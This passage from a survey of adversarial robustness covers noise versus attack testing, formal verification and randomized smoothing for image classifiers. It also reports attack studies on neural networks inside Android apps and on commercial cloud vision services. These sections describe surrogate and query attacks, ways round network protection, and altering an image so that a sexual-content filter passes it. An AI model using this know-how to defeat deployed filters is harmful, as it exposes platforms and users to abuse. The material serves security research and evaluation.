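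To see whether real networks behave this way, Sutton and colleagues first found a successful attack on each picture where they could. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations with an L2 length of up to two, five or ten times that of the attack. A picture counted as sensitive to noise if even one of the 2,000 changed the answer. For the three smaller sets of images, they trained networks to tell two classes apart and reported the median over several pairs of classes. The noise columns are shares of the pictures on which the attack had worked:

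| Test images | Vulnerable to the attack | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.10% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.20% | – | – | 2.50% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.40% |

Random noise ten times the length of the attack's perturbation revealed the fewest vulnerabilities on ImageNet, whose images have by far the most pixel values, which is consistent with the theory.

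The formula's detailed predictions are less accurate. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times the attack's length, it predicts that 2,000 samples would find an error on fewer than one picture in 5,000, but they found one on about two in five. The formula assumes a flat boundary, and real boundaries are curved, which may explain part of the difference. The attack also looked for the shortest successful change in only one direction, given by the gradient, so the nearest boundary was probably closer than the attack's length. If it were half as far away, the formula would give each sample about a 0.3% chance of causing an error, and at least one of the 2,000 would almost certainly cause one.

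The theory also requires some distance between typical pictures and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which this distance shrinks toward zero as the number of pixel values grows, and the chance that noise causes an error no longer vanishes. They also say a fixed L-infinity limit needs care, because the L2 length of the noise then grows with picture size. PRBench uses such a limit, and at a radius of 8/255 its uniform noise typically moves a picture about 0.018 in any one direction, however many pixels the picture has. The poor result on CINIC-10 suggests that many of its pictures lie about that close to a boundary.

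Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images. Even large noise did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability to attack, and it lowered their accuracy a lot. The noise-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench lost less than one point of accuracy, probably because it was trained with much smaller noise, but it also gained no resistance to AutoAttack.

### How many pixel values an attacker needs

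So far the attacker has controlled every pixel value. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested attackers who control only some of them. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they randomly selected which pixel values to attack and ran PGD on only those, against an undefended ResNet-50.

The success rate fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values (roughly 15,000 of 150,528). The researchers counted every error under attack as a success, including photographs the network already misclassified before the attack, so the rate could never fall to zero.

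A smaller share of the picture has nearly the same effect as a smaller budget. If the attacker controls $k$ of $d$ values, the success rate depends almost entirely on

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{k}{d} \ \text{ for the L-infinity norm,} \qquad \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \ \text{ for the L2 norm.}$$

An attacker who can change a tenth of the values by up to 8/255 can therefore do about as much as one who can change all of them by up to 0.8/255. Undefended networks are often vulnerable even to changes that small, which is why an attack loses little of its effectiveness when it can't change 90% of the values.

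The equal-weight classifier gives the same rules. With an L-infinity budget, $k$ well-chosen moves change the score by $\varepsilon m k$. With an L2 budget, the attacker can spread the whole budget over the $k$ values, moving each by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$, which changes the score by $k \times m \times \varepsilon/\sqrt{k} = \varepsilon m \sqrt{k}$. Godfrey and colleagues found that these rules also held closely for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They take this as support for the idea that adversarial examples come from nearly linear behavior in networks with many inputs.

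In this model, randomly moving each of the $d$ values up or down by $\varepsilon$ typically changes the score by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}$. An attacker who chooses the direction of each move can change the score by the same amount with only $\sqrt{d}$ values, which is about 55 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

In these experiments, the values the attacker controlled were chosen at random, and the attacker chose only how to change them. An attacker who can also choose which values to change should need to change fewer. Godfrey and colleagues note that other researchers have found particular sets of directions in which attacks succeed more often than in random ones.

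### Accidental failures and deliberate attacks

Researchers disagree about which of the two measures matters more. Zhang and colleagues consider probabilistic robustness more relevant to most real applications. In their view, many systems only need to keep the risk of error acceptably low, so a test that counts a picture as a failure because of one harmful change among a vast number is too strict. Engineers already accept small failure rates in other components, and they can use a probability of error in the same kind of risk calculation.

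This is a good argument when the changes come from a noisy camera sensor, because sensor noise isn't chosen to cause errors. The ordinary ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 0%, but it classifies 92.6% of the test pictures correctly both with and without light noise. Using its robust accuracy to predict accidental errors would therefore be badly misleading.

Sutton and colleagues see the same combination of results as a danger. A network that handles noise well looks safe in testing, and random tests are unlikely to reveal the weakness before an attacker finds it. Harmful changes are rare, but that gives little protection against an attacker who can search for them with gradients, queries or a surrogate model.

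If no perturbation within the budget can fool a network on a picture, then no random perturbation within that budget can either, so true robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy under noise of the same maximum size. But high accuracy under noise does not imply high robust accuracy. The noise-trained network had 99.12% accuracy under noise and 0% under attack. A system that someone may want to attack therefore needs an attack test even if it does well against noise.

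Even for accidental changes, the noise in PRBench may be too easy a test. All three types of noise in the study change each pixel value independently, so the contributions cancel. Fog, blur or a shadow changes neighboring pixels together, and those contributions can add up. The definition of probabilistic robustness allows any distribution, so researchers could use one that resembles fog or blur, but they would first have to work out how often such conditions occur and how strong they are.

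### Estimating very small probabilities

Low failure rates are hard to measure by sampling. If a network makes no errors in $N$ independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. PRBench takes 100 samples per picture, so a perfect score on a picture rules out failure rates above about 3% at that confidence level, but can't distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in a billion.

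Averages over the whole test set are much more precise. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified about 9,485 pictures correctly, so its average comes from nearly 950,000 samples. But the average doesn't show which pictures are weak. To show that each picture fails less than once in a million perturbations, a tester would need about three million error-free samples per picture, or 28 billion in all.

Zhang and colleagues point to a more efficient estimator, which Webb and co-authors published in 2019 for cases where failures are very rare. It works in stages, each of which keeps the random samples closest to an error and makes varied copies of them. If each stage keeps the closest tenth, ten stages can estimate a probability as low as one in ten billion without drawing ten billion samples. Later estimators use the network's gradients to reduce the computation further. They steer samples toward errors,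 much as an attacker would, but also account for how unlikely those samples were.

No estimate of this kind can show that a probability is exactly zero, and an attacker needs only one harmful change to exist.

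## Proving how large a change each image withstands

Formal verification can prove that a picture has no adversarial example within a budget, which neither random sampling nor a failed attack can show. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a picture and a budget. It proves that no permitted change alters the network's classification, finds a change that does, or runs out of time or memory.

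On small networks, verifiers can determine almost exactly how large a change each image withstands. On larger networks, they often cannot establish whether an image is vulnerable, so attacks and proofs together give only a range for the share of vulnerable images.

### Bounds and cases

Most networks that researchers verify use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

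Take an invented network with two such neurons and a single pixel value $x$. The value starts at 100 and the budget is eight steps, so $x$ can be anywhere from 92 to 108. The neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x-100), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 100-x),$$

and the true class leads its only rival by $12 - h_1 - h_2$.

A verifier can't try every possible picture, so it calculates bounds one layer at a time. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 8, which gives a lower bound on the lead of 12 − 8 − 8 = −4, and a negative lead would change the answer. This bound is too loose to settle the question, because the two outputs can't both be 8 for the same picture: $h_1$ is 8 only when $x$ is 108, and $h_2$ is 8 only when $x$ is 92.

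The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at least 100, $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 8, so the lead is at least 4. If $x$ is at most 100, $h_1$ is zero and $h_2$ is at most 8, so the lead is again at least 4. These cases cover every permitted value, which completes the proof. With a budget of 13, the lower bound in each case would be −1. The lead reaches −1 at $x = 113$, so the verifier would have found an adversarial example.

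This method is called branch and bound. Every neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Verifiers limit this growth by splitting only where their bounds are too loose, but no known method avoids it entirely. Exact verification is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes worst-case computation that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

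Tighter bounds reduce the splitting. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, $h_1$ is at most $(x-92)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(108-x)/2$. These two bounds add up to 8 for every $x$, which proves a lead of at least 4 without any splitting. In a network with many layers, the errors in such bounds accumulate, so the verifier still has to split.

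### The critical epsilon of an image

An image's critical epsilon is the largest budget at which no permitted change makes the network misclassify it. In the two-neuron example, it is 11 when counted in whole steps, because a change of 12 produces a tie.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimated how large a change each image withstands and studied how this varies across images. They began with 12 MNIST networks that are common in verification research. All were trained in the ordinary way and were fully connected, meaning every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. For each network, the researchers took 100 training images and 100 test images and kept those it classified correctly, leaving 2,301 cases in total.

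The researchers considered 200 budgets, from 0.001 to 0.399. A proof of robustness at one budget also holds at every smaller one, and an adversarial example at one budget also counts at every larger one, so a binary search needs to check only a few of the 200. Because one slow check can delay the search, they ran two at once, at budgets that divided the remaining range into thirds, and canceled one if the other's result made it unnecessary. With a branch-and-bound verifier and a limit of one hour per check, the search took about 12 checks per image and 8,132 processor hours overall.

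If the verifier proved an image safe at a budget of 0.003 and found an adversarial example at 0.005, the researchers recorded 0.003. They also recorded the largest proven budget when checks at larger budgets didn't finish, so their figures are lower bounds. Unfinished checks left a wider gap than usual in only 61 of the 2,301 cases.

The average critical epsilon on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the 12 networks, or about 7 to 17 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The most fragile test image on each network withstood a change of less than three steps.

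### Why one budget is not enough

Two of the networks, `net` and `relu_4_1024`, show how much a single robust accuracy can hide. These are the results for the training images that each network classified correctly:

| | `net` | `relu_4_1024` |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest critical epsilon | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Images proven robust at 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Images proven robust at 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| Average critical epsilon | 0.042 | 0.073 |

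At a perturbation budget of 0.012, which is common in verification research, the two networks have similar robust accuracy, with `net` slightly ahead. At 0.04, `net` is no longer robust on half its images, and `relu_4_1024` is well ahead. A list of critical epsilons gives the robust accuracy at every budget, so it shows that `relu_4_1024` fails on some images at small budgets and that `net` fails on many more as the budget grows.

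Vulnerability depends partly on the image and partly on the network, so an image that is fragile on one network may be fairly safe on another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the test images by critical epsilon on each network and compared the rankings between pairs of networks. The correlation averaged 0.39 and was only 0.13 for `net` and `relu_4_1024`.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test showed no significant departure from a log-normal distribution of critical epsilons, which measure how large a change each image withstands. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so many images withstand only small changes and a few withstand much larger ones. If this pattern held widely, researchers could estimate how many unseen images are vulnerable to changes of any given size.

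The evidence for the log-normal pattern is weak, though. When the researchers used 400 images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported it. They think the test is too strict for large samples of rounded values, but a larger sample also makes a poor fit easier to detect. The samples of 100 and 400 images closely resembled each other, so 100 images may be enough to describe a network's distribution even if no simple formula fits it.

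### Proofs on defended and larger networks

Adversarial training with PGD raised the average critical epsilon of `relu_4_1024` on training images from 0.073 to 0.290, but the network's accuracy on unmodified test images fell from 94.1% to 78.2%. The average critical epsilon doesn't reflect this loss because it excludes misclassified images.

Adversarial training also made proofs harder. The next table gives results for test images on three networks. The traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 networks are convolutional, and the researchers used α,β-CROWN on them, again with an hour per check. The gap is the distance between the largest budget with a proof and the smallest with an adversarial example, averaged over the images that had any result:

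| Network | Training | Images with unfinished checks inside the gap | Images with no result at any budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, `relu_4_1024` | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | Ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |
| German traffic signs | Ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

A gap of 0.046 is about 12/255, which is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their later analysis because so many results were missing.

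Some training methods make proofs easier. DiffAI, whose training loss includes bounds like those a verifier computes, reduced the average gap on a small convolutional MNIST network from 0.012 to 0.006. A form of PGD training increased it to 0.037. Whether a verifier finishes depends partly on how easy the network is to analyze, so its failure to finish is a poor guide to whether the network is vulnerable.

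### The range between attacks and proofs

A successful attack establishes that a picture is vulnerable, and a proof establishes that it is not. At any budget, therefore,

$$\text{share fooled by attacks} \ \le\ \text{share truly vulnerable} \ \le\ 1 - \text{share proven robust}.$$

Better attacks raise the lower limit and better verifiers reduce the upper one. The pictures in between are unresolved.

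The range can be very narrow. On the defended MNIST network where AutoAttack's result came close to the proven robust accuracy, between 6.04% and 6.68% of test images are misclassified or vulnerable.

On harder problems, the range is often much wider. VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organizers run verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report these results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

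| Images | Cases | Proven robust | Adversarial example found | Unresolved | Range for the vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 14.5% to 50% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 19% to 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 0% to 37.5% |

These ranges describe only the competition's cases, not the networks' full test sets. The designers removed pictures that a simpler verifier could prove robust. For the transformers, they also removed pictures on which PGD had found an adversarial example. Each case had a limit of 100 seconds, so a longer run might resolve some of the unresolved ones.

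A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In one set of 50 competition problems, every problem had a hidden adversarial example. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the set, found adversarial examples for all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 problems as proven robust and CORA 18. On the CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported 190 of 200 cases as robust. When the organizers allowed for tiny rounding errors in checking adversarial examples, they counted 19 of those 190 reports as wrong. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its unusually high count.

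### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools competed and α,β-CROWN won again. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks in the contest had between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights. The vision transformers had at most 76,000, less than a thousandth as many as ViT-B, one of the four networks in the QuadAttacK study. The contest's transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

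The largest image classifier tested was VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 cases, with 17 proofs and one adversarial example. But some cases let the attacker change only a single pixel, which leaves little uncertainty about most neurons' values. A verifier can therefore run on a network of this size, but these results don't measure the network's robust accuracy at a standard budget.

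The permitted change can affect verification as much as the number of weights does. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that alter a few pixels by any amount. It verified 99.8% of the test cases when the attacker could alter three pixels, but only 86.6% when the attacker could alter five.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can give guarantees for much larger networks because it never analyzes their insides. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability $p$ of more than one half, no change with an L2 length below

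$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations from the center of a bell curve at which a share $p$ of the curve lies below.

Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The winning class loses votes fastest if a flat boundary separates its region from the others and the image moves straight toward that boundary. Even then, its share of the votes stays above one half until the image has moved a distance $R$.

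With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 99\%$, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a change of that length moves each pixel value by less than one step out of 255. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows changes up to about five times as long, so this certificate does not cover that budget.

The vote also slows classification, and its guarantee is statistical because nobody knows $p$ exactly. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, a tester can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99.993%, which limits the guaranteed radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify, so researchers usually train the network on noisy images first.

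This guarantee covers only the vote. The underlying network, run once without added noise, can still misclassify a picture even if it classifies most noisy copies of that picture correctly. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the PRBench results, in which an ordinary network handled noise well but failed on every picture under attack. It also means that a smoothing certificate can't lower the upper limit on vulnerable pictures for a classifier that people use without the vote.

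## Networks stored inside Android apps

Phone apps let researchers test networks that companies have put into products, whereas the networks in the previous sections came from public collections, research papers or the researchers' own training runs. Many apps send pictures to a server for analysis, but others contain the network itself, so they work without a connection and the pictures stay on the phone.

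Four studies of Android apps that store neural networks report that adversarial examples fooled between 47% and 100% of the apps or networks attacked. The studies with the most selective samples report the highest rates.

### Between white-box and black-box access

Anyone who installs one of these apps receives a copy of its network. If the file is unprotected, an attacker can read the architecture and weights, as in a white-box attack. But the usual file formats for phones let software run a network but not train it, so standard attack programs can't get gradients from the file. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) therefore calls this "grey-box" access.

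An attacker may also find a public network closely related to the one in the app. Developers often fine-tune a free network trained on ImageNet, which means retraining some of its layers for a new task, such as naming plants. The attacker can compute gradients on the public original and use it as a surrogate model. Because the two networks share layers, a change to an image that distorts the features in one can also distort them in the other.

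Even if the file is unreadable, attackers can run the app on their own phones and query it as often as they like.

### Ten apps out of 62,822

For *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) downloaded 62,822 apps from image-related categories of Google Play. They searched the apps for networks in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, and found 267 in 101 apps. They set aside 182 identical networks from Google's Mobile Vision software, which left 85.

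They compared these 85 networks with the public ones on TensorFlow Hub, a Google website. In 43 of them (51%), the layers were more than 80% similar to those of a public network. The paper elsewhere gives the share as 61.18%, which would be 52 networks, but its breakdown by task adds up to 43.

From the 43, the researchers picked ten that developers had fine-tuned from MobileNet, a family of small networks designed for phones, because MobileNet was the most common starting point. For each app, they found ten suitable pictures online and altered them with 11 attack methods, using the related public network as the surrogate. Two researchers checked whether a person could notice the changes.

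The paper reports that all ten apps were "successfully attacked," meaning only that some of the altered pictures fooled each one. The success rate averaged 23%, ranging from 4% for an app that judges whether fruit has gone bad to 57% for one that identifies skin cancers. When the researchers used randomly chosen public networks as surrogates, the average fell to 7%, and these "blind" attacks never worked on six of the apps.

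The attacks may not have caused all of these errors. On the skin cancer app, ten of the 11 blind attacks each produced three errors in ten pictures, and on an app that identifies Pokémon characters, all 11 produced two. Such uniform results would be expected if the networks already misclassified those pictures, but the paper gives no error rates for unaltered pictures. The 16-point gap between the two kinds of attack is a more cautious estimate of what an attacker gained by knowing the relative.

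Apps whose networks were more similar to related public networks were easier to fool, with a correlation of 0.93. Subtracting each app's blind rate lowers the correlation to about 0.76. This still supports the idea that shared networks are a common cause of vulnerability, but the correlation is based on only ten apps.

Ten successes in ten attempts are weak evidence about apps in general, because the researchers did not choose the apps at random. Every app in the test had a known public relative, which the attack needs, and half of the 85 networks had no relative that met the 80% threshold. Even with a random sample, ten successes in ten attempts would show only that the true rate is above 74%, with 95% confidence.

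### A larger sample of fine-tuned networks

For *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen collected 63,112 apps and found TensorFlow Lite networks in 394. They left out 280 apps that used only Google's standard networks. Of the remaining 114, 53 contained fine-tuned versions of public networks, and the attack fooled 38 of those (71.7%).

The same 38 apps make up 33% of the 114 and 10% of the 394. The researchers didn't attack all of these apps, so the lower percentages don't mean that the rest were safe. A weakness in Google's standard networks could affect more apps than weaknesses in all the fine-tuned networks.

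The 15 failures also provide little evidence about robustness. Huang and Chen attribute failures to not having a list of the network's classes, or to having too few pictures for rare tasks such as recognizing prostate cancer. Without these, they could not train a good surrogate.

The new attack needed such pictures because it no longer used the public network unchanged. The researchers retrained it to tell one class from another, imitating the way the app's developer had fine-tuned it. They tested this on networks they had fine-tuned themselves, using 50 correctly classified pictures of a single class each time:

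| Public network | Task | 2021 method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Flowers | 14% | 44% |
| InceptionV3 | Flowers | 4% | 22% |
| ResNet50V2 | Flowers | 6% | 20% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 6% | 24% |
| MobileNetV2 | Traffic signs | 34% | 78% |

Retraining more of the public network's layers did not protect the flower network. In one test, the flower network misclassified 48% of the altered pictures when only its final layer was new, and 56% to 66% when 10 to 60 more layers were retrained.

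The attack succeeded on 94% of pictures in a real app for identifying skin cancer, 76% in one for traffic signs and 56% in one for banknotes. Huang and Chen chose these three apps because errors in them could do serious harm. The rates may not be typical of the other 35 apps they fooled.

### From 62,583 apps to 116 networks

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, covered more file formats and did not require a public relative. Their numbers narrow quickly:

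| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Apps collected from Google Play and other stores | 62,583 |
| Apps with signs of deep learning | 5,573 |
| Apps with a network stored inside | 568 |
| Networks in those apps, counting copies | 960 |
| Distinct networks | 245 |
| Networks fooled by existing attacks without adaptation | 16 (6.53%) |
| Networks fooled in total, including after adaptation | 116 (47.35%) |

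The final percentages are shares of distinct networks, not of apps. Deng and colleagues used a stricter criterion for success than the 2021 study, counting a network as fooled only if a single attack method worked on at least 80% of the sample pictures. Of the ten apps in the 2021 study, only the skin cancer app would have met that criterion, because no method fooled any of the others on more than 70% of pictures. But Deng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet.

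The figure of 6.53% is easy to mistake for a sign of robustness. In fact, the existing attacks could run on only 21 of the networks without adaptation, and they fooled 16 of those. For most of the others, the researchers first had to work out what kind of input the network expected or find a way around its protection:

| Access to the network | Networks | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no adaptation needed | 21 | 16 (76%) |
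| Unprotected, adaptation needed | 156 | 80 (51%) |
| Protected, but recovered | 27 | 7 (26%) |
| Protected, queries only | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Closed format, queries only | 8 | 4 (50%) |

The 129 networks without a successful attack are not necessarily robust. Deng and colleagues say they attacked only networks that process images, but the 245 seem to include every distinct network they found, some of which process sound or text. If so, some of the 129 were never attacked, and the attack success rate for image networks is higher than 47%.

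Developers often quantize networks, storing the weights with less precision to save space. This may have hidden further vulnerabilities. At the largest budget in that comparison, attack success rates were 5 to 10 percentage points lower on quantized networks. The researchers attribute the drop to gradient masking. The success rate of the C&W attack, which they consider less dependent on gradients, fell by only one or two points.

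Counting distinct networks also leaves out how widely developers copy each one. The eight closed-format networks make up 3% of the distinct networks but 25% of all copies. Two networks from the company Megvii account for 110 copies, and one filter for sexual images appeared in 19 apps. An adversarial example that fools one copy should fool the others, provided the apps prepare the picture in the same way. Deng and colleagues report only the number of vulnerable networks, which could therefore differ a lot from the number of vulnerable apps.

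*Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) found 800 distinct networks in 3,064 of about 15,000 apps, tested 100 in popular formats and judged 56% of those vulnerable. The closest comparison is with Deng and colleagues, who fooled 54% of their unprotected networks, although the two studies may define vulnerability differently.

The studies differ far more in the share of apps they found to contain a network, which was 0.16% in the 2021 study and about 20% in this one. They searched different stores and categories and looked for different file formats, so none of them gives a reliable rate for Android apps as a whole.

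### Tampering with the app

Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, report successful attacks on 81.56% of 320 apps. They altered the part of an app that prepares a picture for the network, for instance by changing the picture's rotation, and did not use adversarial examples. The victim would have to install the altered copy of the app.

The researchers started with 1,046 apps, found TensorFlow Lite networks in 517, and focused on the 320 that used ML Kit, a Google toolkit for adding AI features. They managed to change the code of 261 of these (81.56%). They say that most of the altered apps that they tried no longer worked properly, but they show the effect on accuracy in only two, where face detection and the separation of a person from the background failed.

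Even a network with perfect robust accuracy could fail if other software turned its input images sideways. The result therefore measures how easily someone can tamper with an app, and it can't be averaged with the other success rates.

The paper also misstates the 2021 finding about public relatives, applying the 61.18% to networks from 62,822 apps. The percentage referred to 85 networks.

### Protection in 2025 and 2026

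Obfuscating or encrypting a network makes an attack harder. Deng and colleagues extracted networks from 241 of 246 unprotected apps, but from only 13 of 70 protected ones. Other researchers had more success with protected apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 41% of machine-learning apps had no protection and networks could still be extracted from 66% of the protected ones.

More recent results suggest many networks are still accessible. *THEMIS* (2025) presents a tool that adds an ownership mark to a network already inside an app, which requires changing the stored weights. The tool worked on 327 of 403 real apps (81%). These studies used different apps and methods, so their figures can't be used to tell whether protection has become more common.

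Yujin Huang, who led the 2021 and 2022 studies, also led a 2026 review of the field, *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues). It describes current defenses as partial and says they often add substantial overhead. One method of disguising a network reduced the share of weights that an extraction tool could recover from 98.76% to 52.52%, but increased the app's memory use by 28%. Phones can also run a network in a hardware-protected area that other software can't read, but developers still lack widely adopted tools for this. Researchers have found ways to restore gradient calculations to networks in phone formats, which brings grey-box access closer to white-box access.

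Keeping a network secret doesn't make it more robust. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but they found no paper on defending against them on devices. Deng and colleagues had tried adversarial training on a sample of 20 app networks, which stopped about 37.5% of the adversarial examples from working. Deng's team found no evidence that any app used such a defense.

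To harm another user, an attacker with access to the network must also get the altered picture onto that person's phone. The 2026 review describes this as a serious obstacle, since users normally choose what to photograph. The obstacle matters less when an app checks pictures that other people send, or when the attacker is the user. Deng and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a sexual image so that the app's filter lets them upload it.

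## Attacks on commercial image recognition services

An attacker can learn much less about an image classifier that runs on a company's servers than about one contained in an app. A customer uploads a picture, and the service returns labels. The attacker can build adversarial examples on a surrogate model and upload them, or upload many versions of one picture and learn from the labels returned.

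In 2022, researchers tried transfer attacks on four large services and found average success rates of about 3% to 23%, depending on the service and task. Attacks with better-chosen settings succeeded considerably more often, and query attacks on other networks have succeeded with much smaller changes to the images. However, researchers who looked for criminal use of gradient-based attacks found no evidence of it.

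### 36,000 adversarial examples for each task

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. The services had to name objects in 200 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each of ten classes, and tell men from women in 200 face photographs from the Adience dataset. Google's service didn't offer gender classification, so only the other three did the second task.

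The researchers trained many surrogate models for each task. They varied the network's design and depth, whether it was pretrained on all of ImageNet, and whether its training pictures were plain, randomly distorted or adversarial. They ran nine attacks on the surrogates, including FGSM, PGD and C&W. Using 200 pictures for each of the 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, they produced 36,000 adversarial examples per task.

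The average success rates come from 162 of the 180 combinations, which cover three depths of ResNet, two kinds of starting weights, three kinds of training data and nine attacks. The other 18 presumably come from running the nine attacks on two other architectures, Inception V3 and VGG-16.

The fixed-budget attacks used an L-infinity limit of 0.1, or about 25/255. That is more than six times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and it leaves mild but visible noise. Mao and colleagues call their experiment a "stress test."

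### What counts as an error when a service returns many labels

Laboratory classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, and the attacker usually knows the list. A commercial service returns several labels, each with a confidence score, from a vocabulary that outsiders don't know. For one photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but a test that scored only the top label would record an error.

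Mao and colleagues therefore drew up a list of acceptable labels for each class on each service. They sent in the unaltered pictures, read the answers and picked out the relevant labels by hand. They also ignored labels with low scores. If $M_c$ is the list for class $c$ and $\sigma$ is the minimum score, then a response matches class $c$ when

$$\text{at least one returned label } l \text{ with score } s \text{ has } l \in M_c \text{ and } s > \sigma .$$

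They used this test to define two success rates, both as shares of all the adversarial examples sent:

- The misclassification rate is the share for which the response no longer matches the picture's original class. It measures untargeted success.
- The matching rate is the share for which the response matches the wrong class that the surrogate had chosen. It measures targeted success.

Suppose the surrogate classifies an altered baseball picture as a balloon, and Amazon's service returns "Balloon" at 62% and "Baseball" at 55%. Both labels count because the minimum score for Amazon was 50%. The attack therefore succeeds by the matching rate but fails by the misclassification rate. This could not happen with an ordinary classifier, which gives only one label.

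Mao and colleagues accepted "sports" as a correct label for a baseball, so an attack that removed "Baseball" but left "Sports" would count as a failure. Broad lists of accepted labels like this one lower the misclassification rate and raise the matching rate, while lists that are too narrow do the opposite.

The results also depend on the minimum score for keeping a label. It was 50% for Google and Amazon but 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. Mao and colleagues chose these values to discard as many doubtful labels as possible without losing much accuracy on unaltered pictures. Because of these choices and the narrow range of classes, they advise against using the results to rank the services.

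### How often the attacks transferred

These are the average rates over the 162 combinations with ResNet surrogates:

| Service | Objects: misclassification rate | Objects: matching rate | Women labeled as men | Men labeled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

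Mao and colleagues interpret these averages as the success rates an inexperienced attacker could expect from picking settings at random. The rates are low compared with those of white-box attacks. With full access to undefended ImageNet networks and a perturbation limit of 8/255, less than a third of the limit here, AutoAttack caused errors on about 96% of the images the networks had classified correctly.

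On Alibaba's service, the matching rate for objects is higher than the misclassification rate, so many responses must have contained both the wrong label and a correct one.

An attacker who chose the settings well could succeed much more often. The study's statistical model gives average misclassification rates across the four services of about 21% for FGSM, 14% for PGD and 9% for the C&W attack. A separate test used VGG surrogates of four depths. For FGSM with VGG-16, the most effective of the four, the estimated rates are about 45% on Google, 42% on Baidu, 30% on Alibaba and 29% on Amazon. Mao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks perform poorly on average but that a systematic attacker can achieve stable success rates.

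The number of vulnerable pictures is harder to work out, because the rates count adversarial examples and each picture had 162 versions. Alibaba's 6.4% could mean that about 6% of the pictures fooled the service in every version and the rest never did. It could also mean that every picture fooled the service in about ten of its 162 versions, so an attacker who tried enough versions could succeed with any picture.

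The attacks also may not have caused all of the errors, because the researchers counted any pictures that a service would have gotten wrong without the changes.

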